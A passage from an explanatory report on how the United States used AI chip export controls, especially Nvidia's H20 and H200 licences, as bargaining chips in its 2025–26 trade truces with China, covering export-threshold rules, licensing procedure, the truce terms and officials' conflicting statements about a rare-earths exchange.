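# AI chip exports as bargaining chips in the US–China trade negotiations of 2025

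## AI chips, export licences and the trade dispute

In 2025 the United States and China fought a trade dispute with tariffs and export restrictions, then suspended many of these measures in a series of temporary truces. Chips for artificial intelligence became part of the bargaining. In April the US government barred Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. By August it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, and in December President Donald Trump announced that China could also buy a much more powerful chip, the H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. American officials set conditions on who may use the H200, but they made no demands for either chip about the safety of the AI systems that Chinese companies would build or run.

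That omission is relevant beyond the trade dispute. If governments ever try to exchange computing power for measures that lower the risks of AI, the bargaining of 2025 is the closest thing they have to a precedent, because the United States treated access to chips as something to trade. How the bargaining went depended a good deal on what the chips can do and how American export law works.

### What an AI chip does

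The model behind a chatbot is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. To use the model, a computer multiplies the weights by numbers that represent pieces of text, and AI chips do a huge number of these multiplications at once. Developers call these chips' computing power "compute", and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, counts it among the most important inputs to training a new model. According to Epoch AI, one manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and three companies supply the fast memory used with them.

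Training sets the model's weights. The developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights to answer requests without changing them.

The two chip properties that matter here are arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can move numbers from memory to the units that do the arithmetic. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain when each one limits performance. Arithmetic is usually the bottleneck in training, because the chip works on many pieces of text at once and uses each weight many times after fetching it. The same is true of the first stage of inference, when the model reads the user's request. Memory bandwidth is usually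 the bottleneck when the model writes its answer, because it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the chip has to fetch weights from memory again for each one.

Memory speed can limit a chip far more than arithmetic speed does. Suppose, as a rough example, that a model has 100 billion weights that fill 100 gigabytes, and that it runs on a chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second. If the chip has to read every weight for each token, it can write at most 40 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic is. Those 40 tokens require about 8 trillion operations a second, but a modern AI chip can do hundreds of trillions, so most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.

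Operators avoid some of the waste by serving many users together, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. But each conversation also has its own growing store of intermediate results, which the chip must read separately. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that memory remains the limit for that part of the work at any number of users.

A chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can be good for running models even though it is poor for training them. The H20 is such a chip. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes it as a version of Nvidia's H100 with fewer processing cores, which Nvidia optimised for inference and memory bandwidth. The H20 has probably become more useful since Nvidia designed it, because newer "reasoning" models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and Ma and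 Patterson list these models among the trends that put more strain on memory. The distinction between training and running models has also become less clear, because reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts, requires the model to generate a great deal of text.

### What the export threshold measures

An export control is a legal rule that bars certain goods from leaving the country without government permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses and keeps a list of the goods covered. The Wire China recounts that in 2020 the first Trump administration turned to an obscure provision, the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US government control goods from anywhere in the world if they were made with American technology. A chip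 made in Taiwan can therefore need American permission to go to China.

To decide which chips belong on the list, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the definition:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

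MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, BIS adds up their scores.

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip reaches the threshold with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Chips can usually do more operations on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes the speeds comparable. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

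A chipmaker could try to stay below the 4,800 TPP threshold by selling smaller chips for buyers to connect in larger numbers. BIS therefore also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls also apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second band covers data-centre chips of moderate speed and density.

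The formula does not include memory bandwidth, so the H20 could score low enough to stay off the list and still have memory fast enough to run models well.

### Licences, presumptions and letters

Being on the list does not ban a sale outright, but the exporter must apply to BIS for an export licence, which is permission to make that particular sale. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes the procedure. BIS has nine days to decide the application, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that does not respond in time is treated as having no objection. Disputes go through three committees, the highest made up of cabinet secretaries, and can then go to the president. The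 departments have 90 days to complete the whole process, excluding any decision by the president, which has no deadline.

The timetable is a poor guide to how licensing worked in 2025. Current and former officials told The Wire China that approvals had come to a halt while trade negotiations took priority, and that tens of thousands of applications were waiting. A government can use such delays to hold back a sale without refusing the licence.

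BIS also announces in advance how it will review applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials reject an application unless the exporter persuades them to approve it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review, officials presume neither approval nor denial. The law firm Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) interprets a change from the first policy to the second as a sign that BIS will probably approve at least some applications. When BIS made that change for the H200 in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year because companies would now think it worth applying.

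BIS can also require a licence for a chip that is below every threshold. Its regulation on *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* lets it inform a single company that a specific export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in, for example, a Chinese supercomputer. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments. An official can give the notice orally if a signed version follows within two working days.

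Biden officials privately imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's A100 and H100 in August 2022, weeks before publishing any general rule. The Trump administration did the same with the H20 on 9 April 2025. Nvidia (2025) told the stock-market regulator that officials had identified the chips in the notice by their memory bandwidth and the speed of their connections to other chips. This was the only way to restrict a chip that fell within the limit on processing performance. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China*, thought BIS had probably notified Nvidia by letter so that it could act quickly and prevent stockpiling while it worked out a new policy.

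Export licensing is convenient for negotiators because officials can restrict a single product within days, without Congress or public notice, and can lift the restriction just as easily by granting licences. The other side knows this and has reason to wonder how long any permission will last.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The restrictions that the two governments bargained over in 2025 began on 7 October 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them, with a presumption of denial for the chips. Its stated reason was China's military modernisation and surveillance. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) explains that models trained on such chips could help to design and use weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and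 surveillance systems. Nvidia soon began selling two replacements in China, the A800 and H800. It had slowed the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to get under the 2022 limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS based the threshold on total processing performance and performance density instead, which caught both replacements, and extended the controls to foreign facilities of companies with headquarters in China. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits.

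### From fixed controls to bargaining

The Biden administration did not treat controls on AI chips as something to trade with Beijing. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, restated that position in September 2025, telling The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". He argued that the most advanced AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that the United States should never surrender to China. Biden's officials did disagree over where to set the threshold, but they were debating which chips were dangerous to sell, not what China might offer in return. In 2023 the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip about equal to the A800, and the White House and the other departments overruled it.

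In 2025 the United States negotiated over export controls in its trade talks with China. Scholars of negotiation use the term "issue linkage" when one side makes a concession on one subject depend on a concession on another. In a clear example that July, BIS dropped its licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. Rare earths are metals needed for magnets, motors and weapons, and China dominates their processing. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials objected that such bargaining contradicted the past American practice of rejecting Chinese attempts to negotiate over national security controls.

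That kind of linkage may have nothing to do with AI risk, and the same is true of the conditions on a licence. A security condition, which is easily confused with a safety condition, is meant to keep chips away from military or unapproved users. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which governs the H200, requires the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for a military end use. A safety condition would require the buyer or its government to reduce the risks of AI itself. A licence could, for instance, require a Chinese developer to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

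The 2026 rule has nine certifications, and none is a safety condition. The closest one bars cloud providers and their customers from passing the weights of models trained on the chips to users whom the exporter has not disclosed. It limits only who can get the models. All nine certifications could be met even if the chips were used to train a badly tested model that was dangerous to everyone, including its owner.

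### Timeline, April 2025 to November 2026

- **9 April 2025:** The US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- **12 May 2025:** The United States and China announce a first tariff truce after talks in Geneva.
- **15 July 2025:** Nvidia announces that the US government has promised it H20 licences, as reported in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach consistent with US-China framework agreement*.
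- **August 2025:** BIS approves H20 sales on terms that give the government 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- **29 September 2025:** BIS issues the affiliates rule, which extends export bans to companies at least half owned by banned companies.
- **30 October 2025:** Trump and President Xi Jinping meet in Busan, South Korea, and agree a one-year truce.
- **8 December 2025:** Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China, with 25 per cent for the government.
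- **14 and 15 January 2026:** Trump imposes a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, and the BIS rule on the H200 takes effect the next day.
- **24 February 2026:** A Commerce Department official tells a House committee that Nvidia has yet to sell an H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
- **31 May 2026:** BIS confirms, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that foreign branches of Chinese companies need licences too.
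- **10 November 2026:** The one-year suspensions from Busan reach their original end date.

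## What the trade truces exchanged and how they have held

The dispute began with tariffs. In April 2025 Trump raised the US tariff on Chinese goods to 145 per cent and China raised its tariff on American goods to 125 per cent, according to FreightWaves' *White House says China trade deal reached after 'productive' talks*. The two governments then lowered the rates through a series of temporary truces, and from June they also bargained over export controls.

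The table lists the main terms. Whatever one government gave, the other received.

| Agreement | What the United States gave | What China gave | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 12 May 2025 | Cut its general tariff on Chinese goods from 125 to 10 per cent | Cut its retaliatory tariff from 125 to 10 per cent; promised to suspend or remove its other countermeasures since 2 April | 12 August 2025 |
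| London, 9–10 June 2025 | Dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software (in July) | Agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets | Geneva deadline unchanged |
| Stockholm, 28–29 July 2025 | Kept its tariff suspension going | Kept its tariff suspension going | 10 November 2025 |
| Busan, 30 October 2025 | Halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 per cent; suspended the affiliates rule and its measures against Chinese shipping | Suspended its export controls of 9 October and its shipping countermeasures; promised to buy soybeans | 10 November 2026 for most terms |
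| Washington, September 2026 | Extended the Busan truce by two months | Extended the Busan truce by two months | 10 January 2027 |

### Geneva and the tariff deadline

Trump's first order, on 2 April 2025, set a general tariff of 34 per cent on Chinese goods, and two more orders on 8 and 9 April raised it to 125 per cent. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), the United States cancelled the 91 percentage points added by the two later orders and suspended 24 of the original 34 points for 90 days, which left 10 per cent. China made matching changes to its own tariff. Each side cut its tariff by 115 points in total, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025).

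The law firm Fredrikson noted that a separate 20 per cent US tariff, which Trump had imposed over China's role in the fentanyl trade, stayed in force. The 2025 tariffs therefore still added 30 per cent to the cost of Chinese goods.

Trump cancelled most of the tariff increase and suspended only 24 percentage points, which would return automatically if the truce lapsed. The deadline was therefore less threatening than an automatic return to the April rates would have been. Going back to 145 per cent would have required new orders from Trump, and China would probably have responded to those as it had to the first ones.

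The negotiators kept talking during the 90 days. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025), both governments committed to continue the arrangement from 12 August. Trump signed an executive order continuing it, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs* (2025) presents as a way to keep discussions with China going. The new deadline was 10 November.

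### Why magnets gave China leverage

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump's first tariff order, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. The controls also cover oxides, compounds and mixtures of the seven elements, and permanent magnets that contain them, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Rare earth magnets are small and cost little compared with the products that contain them. A modern car has dozens of electric motors, for parts such as the steering, pumps and windows, and many of them use these magnets. If one essential motor is missing, the manufacturer cannot finish the car. Factories tend to keep few parts in stock because storage costs money, so a break in deliveries quickly disrupts assembly.

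China could disrupt manufacturers by approving licences slowly, even if it refused none. Suppose a company that makes steering motors has enough magnets for four weeks, and Chinese officials take ten weeks to approve its supplier's application. The company then has no magnets for six weeks. It cannot easily buy them elsewhere because China dominates processing, and redesigning the motor or building a refinery in another country would take far longer than ten weeks.

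Chip controls put pressure on a buyer much more slowly than magnet controls do, because a factory uses up magnets every day while a data centre can run the chips it has for years. If the United States stops selling chips to China, Chinese developers fall behind as their rivals add newer ones, and they can look for substitutes in the meantime. The harm to China could be larger in the end, but when a negotiating deadline is a few months away, the government whose factories will run short first has the stronger reason to settle.

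The Geneva truce did not solve the magnet problem. China promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States" since 2 April, but the joint statement did not mention rare earths. China's April licensing rules also applied to exports to every country, so China could argue that they were not a measure against the United States.

Raising tariffs again would not have helped Washington much either. It had just cut them, and an increase would not have got magnets to factories before their stocks ran out. The US government needed to offer something that China wanted and that it could deliver quickly, and easing export controls met both needs. BIS had imposed the licence requirement for chip-design software only in late May, and the US lifted it in July as its side of the London exchange. Nvidia announced the promised return of the H20 the same month.

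### The new controls of September and October

The two governments met again in Madrid in September, and soon afterwards each announced a major new export control. BIS issued the first, the affiliates rule, on 29 September. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that American exporters may not supply without a licence. Before the rule, a company's listing did not automatically cover its subsidiaries, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more listed companies. It would, for example, have covered the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, whose Chinese owner is on the list.

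The rule affected many ordinary goods, but it made less difference to advanced AI chips because those already needed a licence for any buyer in China, no matter who owned the buyer.

On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. They covered more elements than the April rules and, much like the American foreign direct product rule, applied to some goods made abroad, specifically those made with Chinese materials. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff. According to Pillsbury, negotiators discussed the tariff, among other subjects, when they met in Kuala Lumpur in late October. Trump and Xi approved the results in Busan a few days later.

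### What the two governments agreed in Busan

The governments issued joint statements after Geneva and Stockholm, but after Busan each published its own account. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), and China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) published remarks by a spokesperson.

They agree on the main exchange, in which the United States suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended its controls of 9 October, each for one year. MOFCOM pairs these suspensions in a single numbered point. It does the same for shipping, where the United States suspended its measures against China's maritime industries and China suspended its response "once the U.S. suspension takes effect".

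The United States removed half of the 20 per cent fentanyl tariff and kept the 24 points suspended until 10 November 2026. This left the tariffs imposed in 2025 at a total of 20 per cent. China agreed to adjust its own tariffs to match, and the White House said China would also suspend all the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since 4 March, including those on American farm products.

Other promises appear only in the American account, or appear there in far more detail:

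- **Soybeans:** China would buy at least 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025 and at least 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. MOFCOM mentioned only an understanding on expanding farm trade.
- **Minerals:** China would issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. The White House called this the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM did not mention general licences.
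- **Chip companies:** China would end its antitrust and other investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain and help to restart shipments from Nexperia's Chinese factories. MOFCOM referred only to "individual cases involving relevant enterprises".

The disagreement over minerals is the most serious. MOFCOM promised to suspend the October measures but did not mention the April licensing requirements, which had caused the original shortage. If the Chinese account is more accurate, China kept the licensing system that had given it leverage and agreed only to grant licenses more generously.

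China made one further concession in November 2025. In 2024 it had banned, in principle, exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials with both civilian and military uses, and had tightened its checks on graphite. It now suspended that ban until 27 November 2026. This was useful to the American chip industry, which uses gallium and germanium, but it did not concern the sale of finished chips.

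Neither account contains any approval of AI chip exports. The H20 had returned to the market in principle three months earlier, and Trump did not announce the H200 decision until 8 December. The governments may have had an unpublished understanding, but under the published terms China gave nothing specific in return for either chip, and the United States could withdraw its permission for both without breaking the truce. The bargain did not include the chips, so a condition about AI safety would have had no obvious place in it.

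The published exchange was also narrower than it looked. When Trump and Xi met, the affiliates rule was a month old and China's October controls were three weeks old. Suspending them mostly returned both countries to their positions in late September, and the American AI chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to bargain over compute, because governments can easily give up restrictions they have just created, and trading these away rewards them for creating new ones before the next round of talks.

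### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and the first meeting, in Beijing in May, added purchases and committees to the truce. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and agreed to buy, in addition to soybeans, at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, prorated for 2026. China also renewed the expired registrations of more than 400 American beef facilities and resumed poultry imports from states free of bird flu.

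The two leaders set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The White House described the first as a way to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods". Advanced AI chips, which BIS controls on national security grounds, presumably do not qualify, so the two countries would not discuss them in their main new trade institution.

The two governments' accounts differed, as they had after Busan. Fortune (2026) reported that MOFCOM announced tariff cuts by both sides on certain products, while the White House did not mention tariffs. Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026) adds that, in the Chinese version, the cuts would be "at equivalent scales" and the US made promises about dairy products, seafood and bird flu in Shandong province. Trivium China described the deal as being about the need to keep negotiating.

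Rare earths were still a problem. The White House reported that China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about limits on the sale of equipment for processing rare earths. Yttrium and scandium are among the seven elements for which China began requiring export licences in April 2025. The United States was still raising these materials six months after Busan, which suggests that the general licences promised there did not amount to removing the controls.

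### How the deadline moved to January 2027

The Busan truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington for the second summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027 after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted to see whether a bigger deal was possible instead of "a series of smaller things", but did not promise to finish one by January.

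Bessent also said that China was on course to buy the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised, but was falling short on a separate pledge, apparently the one from May, to buy other farm products. The soybean pledge is easy to check because it is a single tonnage for a single crop.

The summit produced few public results. Holland and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, described three days of personal diplomacy without major breakthroughs. Trump said farmers would be happy but gave no details. The governments did agree to discuss reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and to set up a working group on agriculture, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). A White House list showed that China planned to trim its tariffs on farm products, medical equipment and raw materials.

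AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) puts the package at $60 billion, which is consistent with each side cutting tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods. The package includes about $17 billion of American farm products, based on China's 2024 imports. The governments had not completed it when they extended the truce in November.

Both then put the extension into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold until 10 January. On 9 November China extended its own suspensions to the same date:

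- It kept 24 points of its tariff on American goods suspended and left 10 per cent in force, as Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026) also reports.
- It prolonged its export-control waivers for certain critical minerals and related technologies.
- It continued to suspend measures against 11 American companies on its unreliable entities list and 16 on its export control list.
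- It went on waiving special port fees for ships linked to the United States, and left its investigation of shipping and shipbuilding supply chains on hold.

### What the court rulings did to American leverage

By the time of the extension, the United States had lost much of the tariff threat behind its side of the truce. Trump had imposed both the general tariff on Chinese goods and the fentanyl tariff under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents special powers in a declared emergency. US courts have since held these tariffs invalid, so the 24 percentage points that the United States had suspended at Geneva, and again at Busan, could no longer return when a deadline passed.

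When the Chinese tariff commission announced the November extension, it noted that the US government had repeatedly said it intended to replace the emergency tariffs with tariffs under Section 301, a part of American trade law aimed at unfair foreign practices, AsiaOne reports. The commission said China would watch what the United States did and adjust its own tariffs accordingly. Section 301 requires an investigation first, so a president cannot use it to raise tariffs twice in two days, as Trump did with the emergency tariffs in April 2025.

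The rulings did not affect export controls, which rest on a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Export controls are now the faster of the two tools, so they have probably become more valuable to American negotiators. That makes it more tempting to bargain with the chip controls too, whatever their original purpose.

### Shenzhen and the minerals pause

The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. It brought no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and that Xi asked for more communication on trade. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained,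 according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits.

China's pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony export ban ran on a separate timetable and was due to end on 27 November. On 24 November, MOFCOM extended the pause to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China kept the part of the 2024 measure that bans exports of goods with military uses to American military users. In the Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said the decision showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

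The timing partly supports that reading. The United States had just tightened its rules on AI chips, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the truce. China could have responded by letting the pause on minerals lapse, but it extended the pause instead. The extension was for only two months, after a first suspension of a year, so China will face the same choice on 27 January, seventeen days after the rest of the truce expires.

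## The H20: restricted in April 2025, released in July

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China on security grounds. In July two members of Trump's cabinet said that the chip had been part of the bargaining over rare earths, though the published terms of the truces did not mention AI chips. If the two officials were right, the United States has already traded AI chips for a Chinese concession, but their account doesn't fit well with what the government said and did at the time.

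### How Nvidia designed the chip

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023, soon after BIS tightened its export limits. *Back to the Future*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, explains that Nvidia greatly reduced the chip's raw computing power but gave it better memory.

Nvidia rates the H20 at 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 296 × 8 = 2,368, about half the main threshold of 4,800. BIS's second band of controls starts at 2,400 for a chip of the H20's density, and the H20 is just below that too. Richard Windsor, an industry blogger quoted by Mobile World Live, estimated that the H20 had 14 per cent of the computing throughput of Nvidia's high-end H100.

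Nvidia did not have to cut memory bandwidth to meet the limits. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with about 3,350 for the H100, so it can generate an answer for one user at least as fast. Training a model would take nearly seven times as long on the H20 as on the H100.

The H20 also runs CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which most AI developers already use. Rhodium Group judged CUDA far easier to use than the equivalent from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, thought the H20 was better than many, and perhaps most, Chinese chips. He added that China could not make enough chips of its own (Feng and Allyn, 2025, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*).

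Chinese companies reportedly bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025 because they expected a ban. Much of that was presumably undelivered orders, since Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales between late January and 9 April.

### The restriction of April 2025

Two people who knew of the plan told Feng and Allyn that officials had been preparing for months to restrict the H20. Pressure from Congress had grown after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot in January that performed far better than many Americans expected. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the chip.

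In early April, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Both of Feng and Allyn's sources said that the White House put the planned restrictions on hold after the dinner, and one said that it did so after Nvidia promised new investments in American data centres. On 9 April, the day Feng and Allyn's report appeared, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all.

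The stated reason was a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* argued that the supercomputer DeepSeek used to train one of its models probably broke existing American restrictions.

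Nvidia had no grace period to sell its inventory, and the H20 had no market outside China. The company first expected up to $5.5 billion in charges for unsold chips and commitments to suppliers. The final charge was $4.5 billion, lower than expected because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials, according to Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Nvidia was also unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. For the next quarter, Nvidia (2025) forecast total revenue of about $45 billion, after accounting for roughly $8 billion in lost H20 sales.

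AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, had a similar problem with its MI308 chip. It warned investors in a *Form 8-K* (2025) that charges could reach about $800 million, and later recorded roughly that amount (AMD, 2025).

After the 2023 rules, Nvidia designed a weaker chip that it could keep selling in China. This time, Huang told investors that the company could not weaken its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20, any further to comply. Nvidia had no replacement ready, so its best hope of returning to the Chinese market was to persuade the US government to reverse its decision.

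### How Nvidia got its assurance

Huang spent the next three months trying to do that. He travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and won over allies in the White House, according to the New York Times report excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. On 10 July he met Trump at the White House. The Next Platform's *The Art Of The GPU Deal* (2025) notes that neither side disclosed what they discussed.

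Nvidia announced late on 14 July (15 July in China) that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had assured it of licences. The Commerce Department gave AMD similar assurances for the MI308, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's u-turn on Nvidia spurs talk of grand bargain with China*.

Neither company could ship chips based on an assurance alone. Officials began reviewing the H20 applications only in late July. By 27 August, some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had not shipped any chips under them, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

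### What officials said about a trade for rare earths

American officials described the connection between the H20 and rare earths very differently in June and July:

- **9 June:** As the London talks began, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the United States would ease controls on some chips if China released rare earths. He excluded the H20, which he counted as "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025).
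- **11 June:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate committee that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths". Asked about plans to give China more access to advanced chips, he said the administration had "done just the opposite" by restricting the H20, as Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025) reports.
- **12 June:** Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to a House committee. Asked whether he had approved any export controls to strengthen the American position in trade talks, he said that BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy. The Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) later quoted this testimony in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
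- **15 July:** Lutnick told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." He also told the broadcaster CNBC that in the magnets deal "we told them that we would start to resell them", according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025).
- **15 July:** Bessent called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Asked again about a quid pro quo, he said it was "all part of a mosaic". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the same day that it was part of the overall trade negotiation. Both remarks are in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*.
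- **13 August:** Bessent said that the United States was willing to negotiate over the H20 because the chip raised no national security issues, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

Bessent's June and July statements are hard to reconcile. He was one of three lead negotiators in London, and the day after the talks ended he denied that there was an exchange. If the negotiators had already promised to release the H20, his denial was misleading at best. If they had not, it is unclear how they "used" the chip in London, beyond perhaps reminding China that the restriction existed.

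Lutnick said more specifically that American officials told China they would resume sales, but he gave Reuters no further details. His claim and Bessent's denial could both be true if the offer came after 11 June, while the two governments were carrying out the London terms. But that timing wouldn't reconcile the denial with Bessent's July statement, which said the bargaining took place in Geneva and London.

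The officials' descriptions of the H20 also changed. In June, Bessent called it "a very upper-end chip", much as Hassett had. By mid-July, Lutnick was calling it Nvidia's "fourth-best" and Sacks "a heavily deprecated chip", although Nvidia had not altered it in the intervening five weeks.

### China's account

China did not publicly confirm an exchange. On 7 June, its Commerce Ministry said it had approved some rare earth applications in accordance with the law and would approve more. Later that month, it said it was speeding up its reviews, according to Fortune (2025). When reporters asked about the H20 on 15 July, a foreign ministry spokesperson criticised the use of technology and trade as political weapons and did not mention a deal.

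China's silence is weak evidence against an exchange, because China had a reason not to admit to one. It presented its rare earth licensing as a lawful review of goods with military uses, and acknowledging that it had traded approvals for chips would have undermined that defence.

China wanted looser controls on AI chips, which The Japan Times described as one of its biggest requests of American officials in recent years. *U.S., China Ease Rare Earth and Chip Export Controls* (2025), an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, covered the resumption of rare earth exports and the return of the H20 together, but this doesn't establish that either government made one depend on the other.

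### Why the government released the H20

#### A planned exchange

Lutnick, Bessent and Sacks all connected the H20 with the trade talks, and Trump had done something similar before. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* recounts that in 2018, during an earlier round of trade negotiations, he lifted a ban on American sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, at Xi's personal request. The timing of the H20 restriction also suggests a link to the trade dispute. Rhodium Group notes that the government imposed it on the day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent. It also notes that BIS never followed its letters to companies with a published rule, and a restriction without one is easy to trade away.

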